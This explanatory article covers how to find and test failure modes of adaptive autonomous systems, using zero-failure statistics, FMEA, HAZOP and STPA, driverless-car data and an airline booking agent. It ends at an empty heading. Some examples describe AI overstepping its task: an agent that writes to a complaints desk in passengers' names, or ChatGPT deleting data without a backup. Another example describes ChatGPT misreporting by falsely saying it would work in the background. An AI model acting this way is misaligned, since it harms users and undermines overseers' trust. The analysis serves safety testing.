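# Identifying and Testing the Failure Modes of Adaptive Autonomous Systems at an Affordable Cost

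## Why every situation cannot be tested

An adaptive autonomous system chooses its own actions, and its behaviour changes with experience, circumstances or updates. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft that replan their own routes, server software that reconfigures itself under load, and language-model agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools (other programs) over many steps. The adaptation logic is the part that decides when and how the system's behaviour changes. It may be a single rule, such as slowing down when a camera becomes unreliable, or a learning process that runs for as long as the system is in use.

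An airline might use an agent to change bookings. When a passenger writes to ask for a later flight, the agent handles the request with four tools, which let it read a booking, change a booking, charge a card and send a message. After each case, it also revises its own written procedure for handling requests, and it follows the revised version in the next case.

Suppose the tool that reads bookings returns a fare that is a week out of date. The stale fare is a fault, the underlying cause of a problem. If the agent then charges the passenger $300 instead of the $180 owed, the charge is a failure, meaning behaviour that departs from the system's requirements. A fault does not always lead to a failure. The agent might read the booking again before charging, see that the fares differ and stop. A fault can also exist when every tool works, such as a bad line in the agent's procedure that tells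 it to waive the fee if the passenger sounds upset. The car industry has separate standards for problems with and without a broken component. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO 26262 as covering malfunctioning electronics and ISO 21448 as covering functions that fall short without any component fault.

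A failure mode is a distinct way of failing that can include many individual failures. For example, "charges the card on out-of-date information" covers both the $300 charge and a charge for a seat that is no longer available. How testers group failures affects how reliable their evidence is. Salako and Muhammad study records that count the failures of a car's safety monitor without noting whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They find that such records can support dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

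A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad conditions. The booking agent is in a hazardous state whenever it is about to charge a card and has not checked the fare recently, though this usually causes no harm. A scenario is one fully specified test situation, including its surroundings and events. For example, a passenger with one child and a non-refundable ticket asks for a later flight three hours before departure, and the first attempt to charge the card times out. The time-out is a disturbance, which is anything in the surroundings that the tester varies to provoke a failure.

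A test campaign must list the problems that could arise, check how the system reacts to each, and stay within the test budget, which is the number of tests, or the money and time, available. These goals conflict because a longer list of problems needs more tests, and a test used on a known problem cannot be used to search for an unknown one. There would be no conflict if the budget covered every situation, but there are too many situations to test them all.

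### Too many combinations

The booking agent's behaviour might depend on ten conditions, such as the fare type, the number of travellers, the hours left before departure, the payment method, and the passenger's language. If each condition has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per test, a tester working around the clock would need about 18.6 years to try them all.

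Software has an advantage over cars here because a tester can run many copies at once. A thousand copies of the agent would finish in a week, but at ten cents each, the tests would still cost close to a million dollars. Each further condition with five values multiplies the total by five, so fifteen conditions give about 30.5 billion combinations, which would take the same thousand copies 58 years to test. Testing each combination once may not be enough either, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and an agent that handles a case correctly once can get the identical case wrong the next time.

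Most failures of interest unfold over time, but even these figures count each test as a single event. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that the system and its surroundings keep acting on each other, so a tester has to search a space of whole sequences. Suppose the booking agent makes twelve tool calls in a case, and each call can succeed, time out or return a wrong value. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, sequences for each combination of the ten conditions, and about 5.2 trillion for all the combinations together.

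Engineers can prove some systems correct through formal verification, in which they model the system mathematically and show that no possible execution violates the requirement. Corso and colleagues point out that this method struggles with large problems because it considers every execution, and that it needs a model of the system's internal workings. They say such techniques cannot handle large neural networks. The remaining option is black-box testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs, but proving that no failure exists this way may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

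Because testers cannot try every full combination of values, they can instead cover every pair or triple of values with a small set of tests called a covering array. Or they can draw cases at random and estimate only how often the system fails.

### What a run without failures proves

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on a randomly drawn case. It handles one case correctly with probability 1 − p, and if the cases are independent it handles n in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean run, statisticians conventionally draw the line at a probability of 5%:

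(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of sets of n tests would produce at least one failure. The bound does not mean that the failure rate is zero, or that it has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before testing began.

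The table gives the exact number of clean tests for several targets.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one minute a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.1 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 20.8 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

An airline that wants to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.74, so the airline needs about 47,400 tests in total, with no second failure. Requiring 99% confidence raises the 3 to about 4.6, which means about 46,000 tests even if none fail.

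Running 30,000 tests without a failure requires far fewer tests than covering all 9.8 million combinations, but it only helps estimate the overall failure rate and does not show which combinations fail. If all combinations were equally common, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could still fail every time on 976 of them. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 requests a day would see ten failures a day.

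The bound also rests on conditions that real test campaigns meet only approximately. The tester must draw cases in the proportions in which they occur in use, and must recognise a failure when one occurs. The cases must also be independent, so thirty thousand rewordings of one easy request count as far fewer than thirty thousand tests. Salako and Muhammad call the independence assumption approximate at best for the software in a car, since each decision in a drive affects the next.

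### The mileage calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to driverless cars, with each mile as a test and each death as a failure. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars, the forerunners of the Waymo fleet, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

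The 275 million miles is a lower limit because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A stricter safety target also requires more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, aims for half that rate with a safety factor of 2, and calculates a requirement of 844 million failure-free miles. More common events require far fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety in terms of deaths and injuries before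 they went on sale.

A decade later, one fleet has very probably covered the distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. But it was carrying paying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence before release. The miles are also not known to be free of deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes within a broader category, serious injury or worse, and says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

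The result for the broader category is clear. Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55. That implies about 3 crashes where 58 would be expected. As the arithmetic predicts, the result for the more common outcome became clear first, while a quarter of a billion miles has not been enough to settle it for the rarest and worst one.

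### When the system changes

Everything so far assumes that p is fixed. Corso and colleagues make this assumption explicit. In their notation, a function f maps a sequence of disturbances to a sequence of states, and they hold the system and its environment fixed so that only the disturbances vary. The assumption fails for an adaptive system because f itself changes.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US Department of Defense, published a report on how to license such systems, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016). The report deals mainly with systems that learn, whose response to the same input can change after they enter service. Exhaustive testing of the final system is impossible at any budget because there is no final system, and Tate, Grier and colleagues argue that in practice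 there may be no "end of test phase". They also argue that testers have more to establish than with an ordinary machine, which only has to carry out commands faithfully. An adaptive autonomous system also has to command itself, possibly among people and machines that are adapting too.

Learning makes the combinatorial problem worse. The booking agent's behavior depends on its procedure, which depends on the cases it has already seen and their order. With 9,765,625 kinds of case, there are about 95 trillion possible histories after only two cases. Some histories will lead to the same procedure, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

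The effect on the zero-failure bound is worse. Strictly, the formula applies only when all n tests are of the same system. The agent revises its procedure after every case, so each version handles only one. After one test without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

Pooling test results across versions can hide a fault in the newest one, because the pooled failure rate describes the average version. Suppose testers run 30,000 cases over 300 successive versions of the procedure, 100 cases each, and see no failures. The pooled results support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But if the first 299 versions never fail and the last revision introduced a mistake that spoils 1 case in 100, the campaign would still have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no failures. The version that goes into service would then fail a hundred times as often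 as the pooled figure suggests.

There is still a reasonable case for pooling evidence across versions. Waymo combines its miles across software and hardware releases, arguing that splitting them weakens the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total, and that studies of earlier safety features such as automatic braking pool data even across manufacturers. It assesses each new release separately before deployment. Salako and Muhammad point to work that carries evidence across a change more formally, by combining the old record with an assumption that the change was an improvement. This seems the right approach because it makes the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it. The assumption may be sound for a release that engineers have reviewed and tested, but it has much less support when the change is a note that an agent wrote to itself a minute ago. *On the Need for a Statistical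 Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that models that extrapolate a falling failure rate as developers fix bugs can be accurate in general and still occasionally produce seriously wrong predictions.

Waymo's freeway service shows that a change meant to fix a failure mode may not remove it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that incidents in May 2026 led to restrictions and corrective actions, and that the company began bringing back freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, also citing a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company's crash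 comparison could not have revealed the problem because it covers surface streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road now may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unknown performance in untested scenarios, caused by opaque software and AI components, as one of the main difficulties. It recommends iterative and continuous testing, and covers tests from early simulation until after the military has accepted a system and begun using it.

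Continuous testing also has to fit a budget. If an airline updated its agent monthly and wanted new evidence each time that the failure rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, it would need to run about 360,000 tests a year without a failure. If the agent changed after every case, there would be no time to finish even one round of these tests between changes. Tate and colleagues instead propose retesting after changes and licensing a system in stages, starting with the narrow conditions in which confidence is highest.

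## Listing failure modes from the design

Even if an airline approves its booking agent only for simple requests, testers need a list of what could go wrong with those requests. Records of past failures supply part of the list, but a new system has none, so engineers also work from the design before running any tests. They examine the system's parts in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), deviations from what the designers intended in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and the commands one part of the system gives another in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

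### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts with the smallest parts and works up to the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes it in five steps. The analyst divides the system into parts, states what each part is for, lists how each could fail, with the cause and effect, scores the risk, and proposes a countermeasure.

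The booking agent's parts are its four tools, the language model and the written procedure. The tool that reads bookings could return nothing, another passenger's booking, or an old fare. For the old fare, the cause might be a saved copy that nobody refreshed, the effect a wrong charge, and the countermeasure checking when the copy was last updated. Listing failures this way works well for a tool with a narrow job but less well for the language model, because passengers can ask it for anything and the list has no obvious end. Sulaman and colleagues also note that FMEA considers only a single cause for each effect. A fare that changes at midnight and a passenger who takes an hour to reply would be in separate rows, so the analyst could miss that they cause harm only together.

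To decide which rows matter most, the analyst calculates a priority number:

priority = severity × occurrence × detection

Sulaman and colleagues score each factor from 1 to 5, so the number can be as high as 125. They analysed a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. Two of their 21 rows show the trouble with multiplying:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
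|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collision warning does not appear | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| An attacker poses as a measuring device | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The missing warning gets a higher priority number than the attack, although the attack has the highest possible severity. Sulaman and colleagues call the priority number misleading in some cases and give the attack as their example.

Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, but they are only ranks. On this occurrence scale, 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and 5 for 50%, so a fivefold increase in the score represents a 5,000-fold increase in probability. If a 3 stands for 1%, the warning is 100 times as likely to fail as the attack is to happen. Leaving detection aside, the attack should then come first only if it does more than 100 times as much harm as the failed warning. Severity scores of 5 and 3 don't show whether it does, so the order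 in the table may be wrong.

Analysts can read the detection score in either direction. Sulaman and colleagues define 5 as a very high chance that current checks will catch the cause, but in a worked example they give a 4 to a fault with only a 20–39% chance of being caught. The second reading, in which a higher score means the fault is harder to catch, makes more sense because a hidden fault deserves a higher priority. A faulty estimate of the collision risk scores 4 × 4 × 5 = 80, the joint highest in their analysis, but would score only 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 if the detection scale were reversed.

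A safer rule is to test every failure mode of the highest severity at least once, whatever the product of its ranks. Ordering the remaining tests by expected benefit requires estimates of probability and cost, which ranks cannot replace.

### Hazard and operability studies

A HAZOP begins with what the designers meant each step to do. To find ways the system could depart from that intention, a team takes a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "early", "late" and "reverse", and asks what each would mean for each step. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each departure. According to Sulaman and colleagues, the team usually has five or six analysts and a leader.

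Suppose the step is "move the passenger to the later flight". "More" could mean that the agent also moves other travellers on the same booking who did not ask to change. "Late" could mean that it makes the change after check-in has closed, and "reverse" that it moves the passenger to an earlier flight. The team skips combinations that make no sense. The guide words are useful because they make the team consider deviations that seem too odd to raise unprompted.

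HAZOP depends on each step having a clear intended result. For this reason, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using it in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where they analysed how an AI company might use a coding agent internally. They also decided against FMEA, because it is less suited to risks that come from how parts interact. The objection to HAZOP applies less to the booking agent. Although the agent chooses its own sequence of steps, each step is a call to one of four tools, and a team can apply guide words to those calls.

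### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can happen when every part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The vibration produces a false signal that the craft has touched down, so the computer switches off the thruster and the craft crashes. An analyst looking for broken parts could easily miss this, because the fault is in the computer's information about the craft. STPA looks for such cases by treating safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

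First, the analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the airline, the losses might include a passenger losing money or missing a trip. One hazard is that a booking differs from what the passenger agreed to, and another is that a payment does not match the booking. The *STPA Handbook* advises listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual parts of the system in them. "The reading tool returns an old fare" mentions a part, so it is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

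Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. Arrows pointing down are commands, called control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Airline staff are at the top because they set the fare rules and can suspend the agent. Below them is the adaptation logic that rewrites the agent's procedure, then the agent, and at the bottom the booking system and the card processor. Each controller has a process model, its beliefs about whatever it controls. The agent's process model includes which flight the passenger is on and what fare they accepted. The drawing alone can expose a flaw. In this one, staff can suspend the agent, but no arrow shows them receiving the revised procedure, so they might not know when to suspend it.

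Third, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and the table applies them to "change booking".

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves the booking unchanged after the passenger has accepted the fare and paid |
| Given when harmful | The agent sends the change again when the booking has already moved, which incurs a second fee |
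| Wrong time or order | The agent gives up the old seat before the card payment has gone through |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent moves a parent and leaves the child on the old flight, or goes on to move colleagues who did not ask |

The last row applies only to actions that take time, so it applies here if the tool moves travellers one by one. If one call moved the whole party, the analyst would mark the row as not applicable. A kind can also have several entries. For example, changing the booking of a passenger who only asked about the price is another case of an action given when harmful. Every entry must state the actual circumstances that make the action unsafe, even if the agent believes otherwise.

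The agent has four tools, the adaptation logic has one action (rewriting the procedure), and the staff have two. Seven actions with four kinds each make 28 cells to fill. Even with several entries per cell, that is manageable compared with 9.8 million combinations of conditions.

Fourth, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action would happen. The *STPA Handbook* lists the main causes. The controller may break down, follow a flawed rule, receive an unsafe command from above, or have an incorrect model of the system because feedback was wrong, late, missing or misread. A correct command may also be lost or altered on its way to the controlled system. The list also includes rules that were adequate at first but become inadequate as things change, a cause especially relevant to adaptive systems. Newcomers tend to get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*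 (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios that also helps reviewers find gaps.

The second row of the table gives a loss scenario that testers can use directly. The agent sends the change, the booking system carries it out, and the confirmation gets lost. The tool reports a time-out, so the agent treats the change as failed and sends it again.

As a test, it could look like this:

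- **Situation:** A passenger on the 14:00 flight has accepted a move to 18:00 and paid the $180.
- **Fault:** The booking system makes the change, but the tool reports a time-out.
- **Correct reaction:** The agent reads the booking again before doing anything else, finds the passenger on the 18:00 flight, and confirms it to them. It sends no second change and makes no further charge.
- **Failure:** The agent sends a second change, charges the card again, or tells the passenger that the change did not work.

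A second test is needed in which the time-out is real and the booking has not moved. The correct reaction in that case is to read the booking and try again. Without this test, an agent could pass by never retrying anything. Testers run both tests by fault injection, which means causing the time-out on purpose. They can repeat both tests after every revision of the procedure, because the correct reaction does not depend on the procedure's wording.

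### How many hazards each method finds

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from a known accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The 21 participants were students, most with little experience of safety analysis. They formed three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a collision-warning system for aircraft). Participants had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. The researchers counted safety requirements for the software, which are closely related to hazards but not identical to them.

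| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

STPA found the most failure modes and took the longest, and both differences from FMEA were statistically significant. It also found slightly more per hour, about 23% of the total compared with 21% for FMEA.

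But the shares in the first column add up to exactly 100%, so either no two groups working on the same system reported the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they counted duplicates separately, the 44% is STPA's share of everything the students wrote down, and it could be high partly because STPA produces more entries. A requirement that all the groups missed also doesn't lower any group's score. Each average comes from only three group reports.

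Sulaman and colleagues did check for duplicates. One of them applied FMEA to the car's collision-avoidance system and found 21 hazards, and another applied STPA and found 22. They matched the lists and counted 30 distinct hazards. Some STPA entries were broader than their FMEA counterparts, so 11 STPA hazards corresponded to 13 FMEA hazards. Only STPA found the other 11 hazards on its list, including several cases of the car braking when it should not. Another 8 appeared only in the FMEA, including a failure to switch between automatic and manual braking, which had one of the highest priority numbers. By their rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same time.

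The overlap also allows an estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA list includes 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If it also includes half of all hazards, its 19 entries imply a total of about 38. The two lists together contain 30 distinct hazards, so both analysts would have missed about 8. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two lists are independent. In practice, a hazard that is obvious to one analyst is often obvious to the other, which would make the true total higher than 38.

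Only one analyst used each method, so the difference in results may come from the analysts rather than the methods, and the comparison is weak evidence that STPA is better. It is stronger evidence for using two methods, since the STPA alone would have missed at least 27% of the known hazards and the FMEA alone at least 37%. For the booking agent, it makes sense to use FMEA on the tools, which have narrow jobs and can break, and STPA on the agent's decisions.

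The main expense is skilled people's time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies new to STPA start with one or two people and a single threat. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety can learn the method within a few weeks, and notes that later analyses can often reuse parts of the first.

### Analyses written by language models

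Filling in the same four kinds of unsafe action for every command is tedious, and researchers have begun to give the job to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) cites several examples from 2025. Qi and colleagues tried STPA with ChatGPT, Raeisdanaei and colleagues automated the completion and tracing of analyses, and Hong, Timperley and Kästner kept an engineer involved. Tetteh and colleagues object that none of this work examined the tool doing the analysis, even though it can invent a safety standard or write a requirement too vague to test.

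In their own tool, published in July 2026, a language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a kind unnoticed. This is a good design, but it guarantees completeness only for the actions the model included, because the program creates no entries for an action missing from the control structure.

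Tetteh and colleagues first ran the tool on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using five models released in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o listed 45 unsafe control actions per system on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Nobody established how many of these were real and distinct, so the longer lists could be more thorough or just more repetitive.

They then had the tool analyse itself. An STPA of this kind of tool had given them eight operating rules, such as keeping a log of every call to the model and blocking the release of a report with unresolved errors. When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini recovered three. However, the scoring relied on matching patterns of words, so it partly reflects how much text a model receives and writes. In one run,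 the weaker pair recovered six of the eight rules even though its instructions contained none. A longer description of the same tool raised the score from three to eight without adding any parts.

A third experiment gave clearer results. It used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as inventing citations or overlooking kinds of unsafe action. Adding 21 task-specific rules raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

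Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers score the analyses, a check they call the most important one still missing. It is therefore unknown whether the tool finds hazards that an engineer would overlook, or misses some that an engineer would find. A first draft is cheap, since all the experiments together cost tens of dollars. Reviewing it costs more, because an engineer who spends five minutes on each of 183 entries needs about 15 hours for a single system.

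### People as part of the system

In the collision-avoidance comparison, neither method identified any hazards caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. Where people do more, STPA includes them as controllers with their own commands, feedback and beliefs. In one example from the *STPA Handbook*, pilots see a warning that the automatic brake controller is faulty but leave the controller on because their written procedures do not include switching it off.

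Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a more detailed checklist for each point where a person and a machine exchange information. The analyst first asks whether the person uses the machine's output as its designer intended, and considers use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Six questions about the machine follow:

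- How often is its output acceptable?
- Do its unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Can a small change in the input change the output a great deal?
- Does it take account of uncertainty and report its own?
- Does its performance decline gradually near the limits of what it was designed for?

The checklist's example is an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the order keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore it, which is disuse, or accept it without understanding it, which is misuse. The same flaw can therefore lead to opposite human failures, and a tester who checks only whether the recommended order is correct will miss both.

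The booking agent could cause the same problem. If a supervisor must approve every charge above $500 and the agent's requests have been correct for weeks, the supervisor may stop reading them and approve a wrong one. In STPA terms, this is an approval given when harmful, caused by the belief that the agent is always right. Testing the agent alone would not reveal the problem, so the airline could disconnect the card processor, mix a few wrong charges in with the ordinary requests, and count how many the supervisor approves.

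### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

The *STPA Handbook* describes its four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete. That may be true of any action in the diagram, but the analyst still has to include the action and think of the circumstances that make it harmful. Suppose the booking agent learns that the airline's complaints desk often waives fees, and adds a step to its own procedure to write to the desk in the passenger's name. This belongs under "send a message, given when harmful", but few analysts would think to list it.

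Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They think such methods let others inspect an analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for judgement. Because analysts differ, an airline can have two people list failure modes separately and then compare the lists. If the overlap is small, both have probably missed a lot.

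Failure modes are hardest to list from the design when a system changes itself. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes of lost control. They say their work does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, or systems that modify their own training or architecture. The booking agent changes the rule an analyst has just examined when it rewrites its procedure, even though it does not retrain itself.

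An analyst cannot list every procedure the agent might write, but can treat rewriting a procedure as a control action and list the ways it could be unsafe. The adaptation logic might fail to record a correction, delete a necessary check, or adopt a new rule based on one unusual case. Each of these leads to a requirement that testers can check for any revision. For example, the agent must still reread the fare before it charges a card. If a test or a complaint later reveals a failure that doesn't fit any entry on the list, the analyst should correct both the list and the diagram, because the action or belief missing from the diagram may lead to other failures too.

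## Finding failure modes in records of real use

Once the booking agent is answering real passengers, it will fail in some ways that no analyst listed. The airline can learn about these failures from complaints, refunds, disputed card payments and the log of every tool call. Developers whose system is not yet in use can start from records of similar systems, such as other companies' crash reports or the tool-server bug reports that researchers have searched for common faults.

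Testers turn records into tests by collecting them, filtering out the irrelevant ones, grouping similar failures, naming each group, and writing a test that reproduces each group's failure. Suppose the airline collects 1,000 complaints over 20 days. Most are about delays and lost bags, and filtering those out leaves 200 about failures by the agent.

Complaints describe symptoms, so similar complaints can have different causes. Two passengers may both write that the airline charged them twice, when in one case the agent repeated a charge after a time-out and in the other it handled two copies of the same email. One test cannot reproduce both failures, so the analyst should check the log before grouping the complaints. A good name for a group includes the trigger and the wrong action, such as "repeats a charge after a time-out", so that a second analyst can tell whether a new case belongs.

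The tester rebuilds the situation from the log, including what each tool returned and which version of the procedure the agent was following. The first run should use the version that failed. If that version now passes, the tester may have left out something important, or the failure may only happen sometimes. By the formula for clean runs, the tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of ten.

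### Driving tests from crash reports

Parashar and Fan (2026) automated most of these steps in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*. They used the crash reports that driverless-car operators file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. Each report has fixed categories, such as road type, and most include a written account of the crash.

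They started with 2,295 crashes and dropped those with a redacted account, which left 1,911. They then kept only the crashes in which each vehicle was going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator reproduces those movements easily, which left 235. They defined each scenario template by four categories: the road type, whether there were road works, and the movement of each of the two vehicles. They counted 25 permissible templates, but only 14 appeared in the records. One template, in which both cars went straight at an intersection without road works, accounted for 104 crashes.

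K-means, a standard algorithm, then sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups, using each crash's template and six numbers that summarised the wording of its account. Including the wording let the algorithm separate crashes that had the same template but happened differently.

For each group, the language model GPT-5.2 first rewrote an account to leave out irrelevant details and fit what the simulator could show. It then converted the new account into settings, such as the cars' speeds, the gap between them and whether the other car brakes suddenly. If the simulated run ended without a collision, the model changed the settings to bring the cars closer together. Four of the 20 tests produced a collision at the first attempt. One round of changes reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16 tests, left it the same in one, and more than doubled it in one.

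All four immediate collisions came from tests with road works. The driving software was a simple car-following rule, and Parashar and Fan observed that it often hit traffic cones even though it kept a safe distance from cars ahead. Only 9 of the 235 crashes involved road works, so a random sample of 20 crashes would have had a 44% chance of including none. Taking one test from each group made the weakness much harder to miss. The result was also partly luck, because the language model had added road works to one of the four tests by mistake.

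By their count, 17 of the 20 tests matched their templates. That count may be too high, since the accounts written for two of the 17 have a car going straight where the template has it turning left. For another group, the records contained no useful description, and the language model made up a plausible crash. An invented crash can still be a good test, but testers should label it as invented because it isn't evidence that such crashes happen.

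The cars in the records ran different software from the rule under test, so the results suggest that other systems' failures can help test a new one. But the demonstration was small and included no comparison with 20 handwritten tests, so the benefit of the automation beyond saving labour is unknown.

### Conversations that went badly

A bad answer from a chatbot is easier to overlook than a crash, because it may leave nothing in the record except the user's annoyance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses that annoyance to find failures. Language-model judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. The judges are not given a list of failure modes to look for. For each conversation they pick out, a judge assesses whether ChatGPT did anything wrong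 that could explain the change, and quotes its evidence. Models then group the diagnoses into themes.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, and the method's value depends on them. If 1 in 100 other conversations breaks a rule, then about 2 in 100 of those with a worsening mood do, and the judges would read 98 harmless conversations to find those two. If the mood worsens in a tenth of all conversations, that tenth would contain only about 18% of the violations. The method roughly doubles the number of violations found per conversation read, which is useful on a fixed budget, but it could miss most of the violations.

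One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could have meant cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and offered no backup, and the user lost all the data. A tester reading only the code could easily have missed the mistake, which became apparent only from the user's reply. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it could not do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. Each message was harmless by itself, so a test of single replies would not have caught the repetition.

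The judge found one case by accident. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge picked out the conversation because the message sounded distressed, although the user was not unhappy with ChatGPT. The filter would have missed a similar request if the message had sounded calm.

To check the grouping, Sheahan compared the judges' findings for three models with what OpenAI already knew about them. For example, the judges found that GPT-5 sounded less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer false statements, which matched public feedback and OpenAI's own tests. This shows that the judges can detect real differences, but not how many of their less familiar diagnoses are correct.

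OpenAI also scored the judges against labels from human experts. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating how serious they were. The test set contained a higher share of bad conversations than real traffic does, which makes any judge's flags look more reliable. For example, if a judge catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, 95% of its flags are correct when half the conversations are bad, but only 27% are correct when 2% are bad. Someone therefore has to confirm a diagnosis before writing a test for it. Some developers skip the diagnosis and replay past conversations through a new model to see whether it behaves better.

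### Failures found in logs

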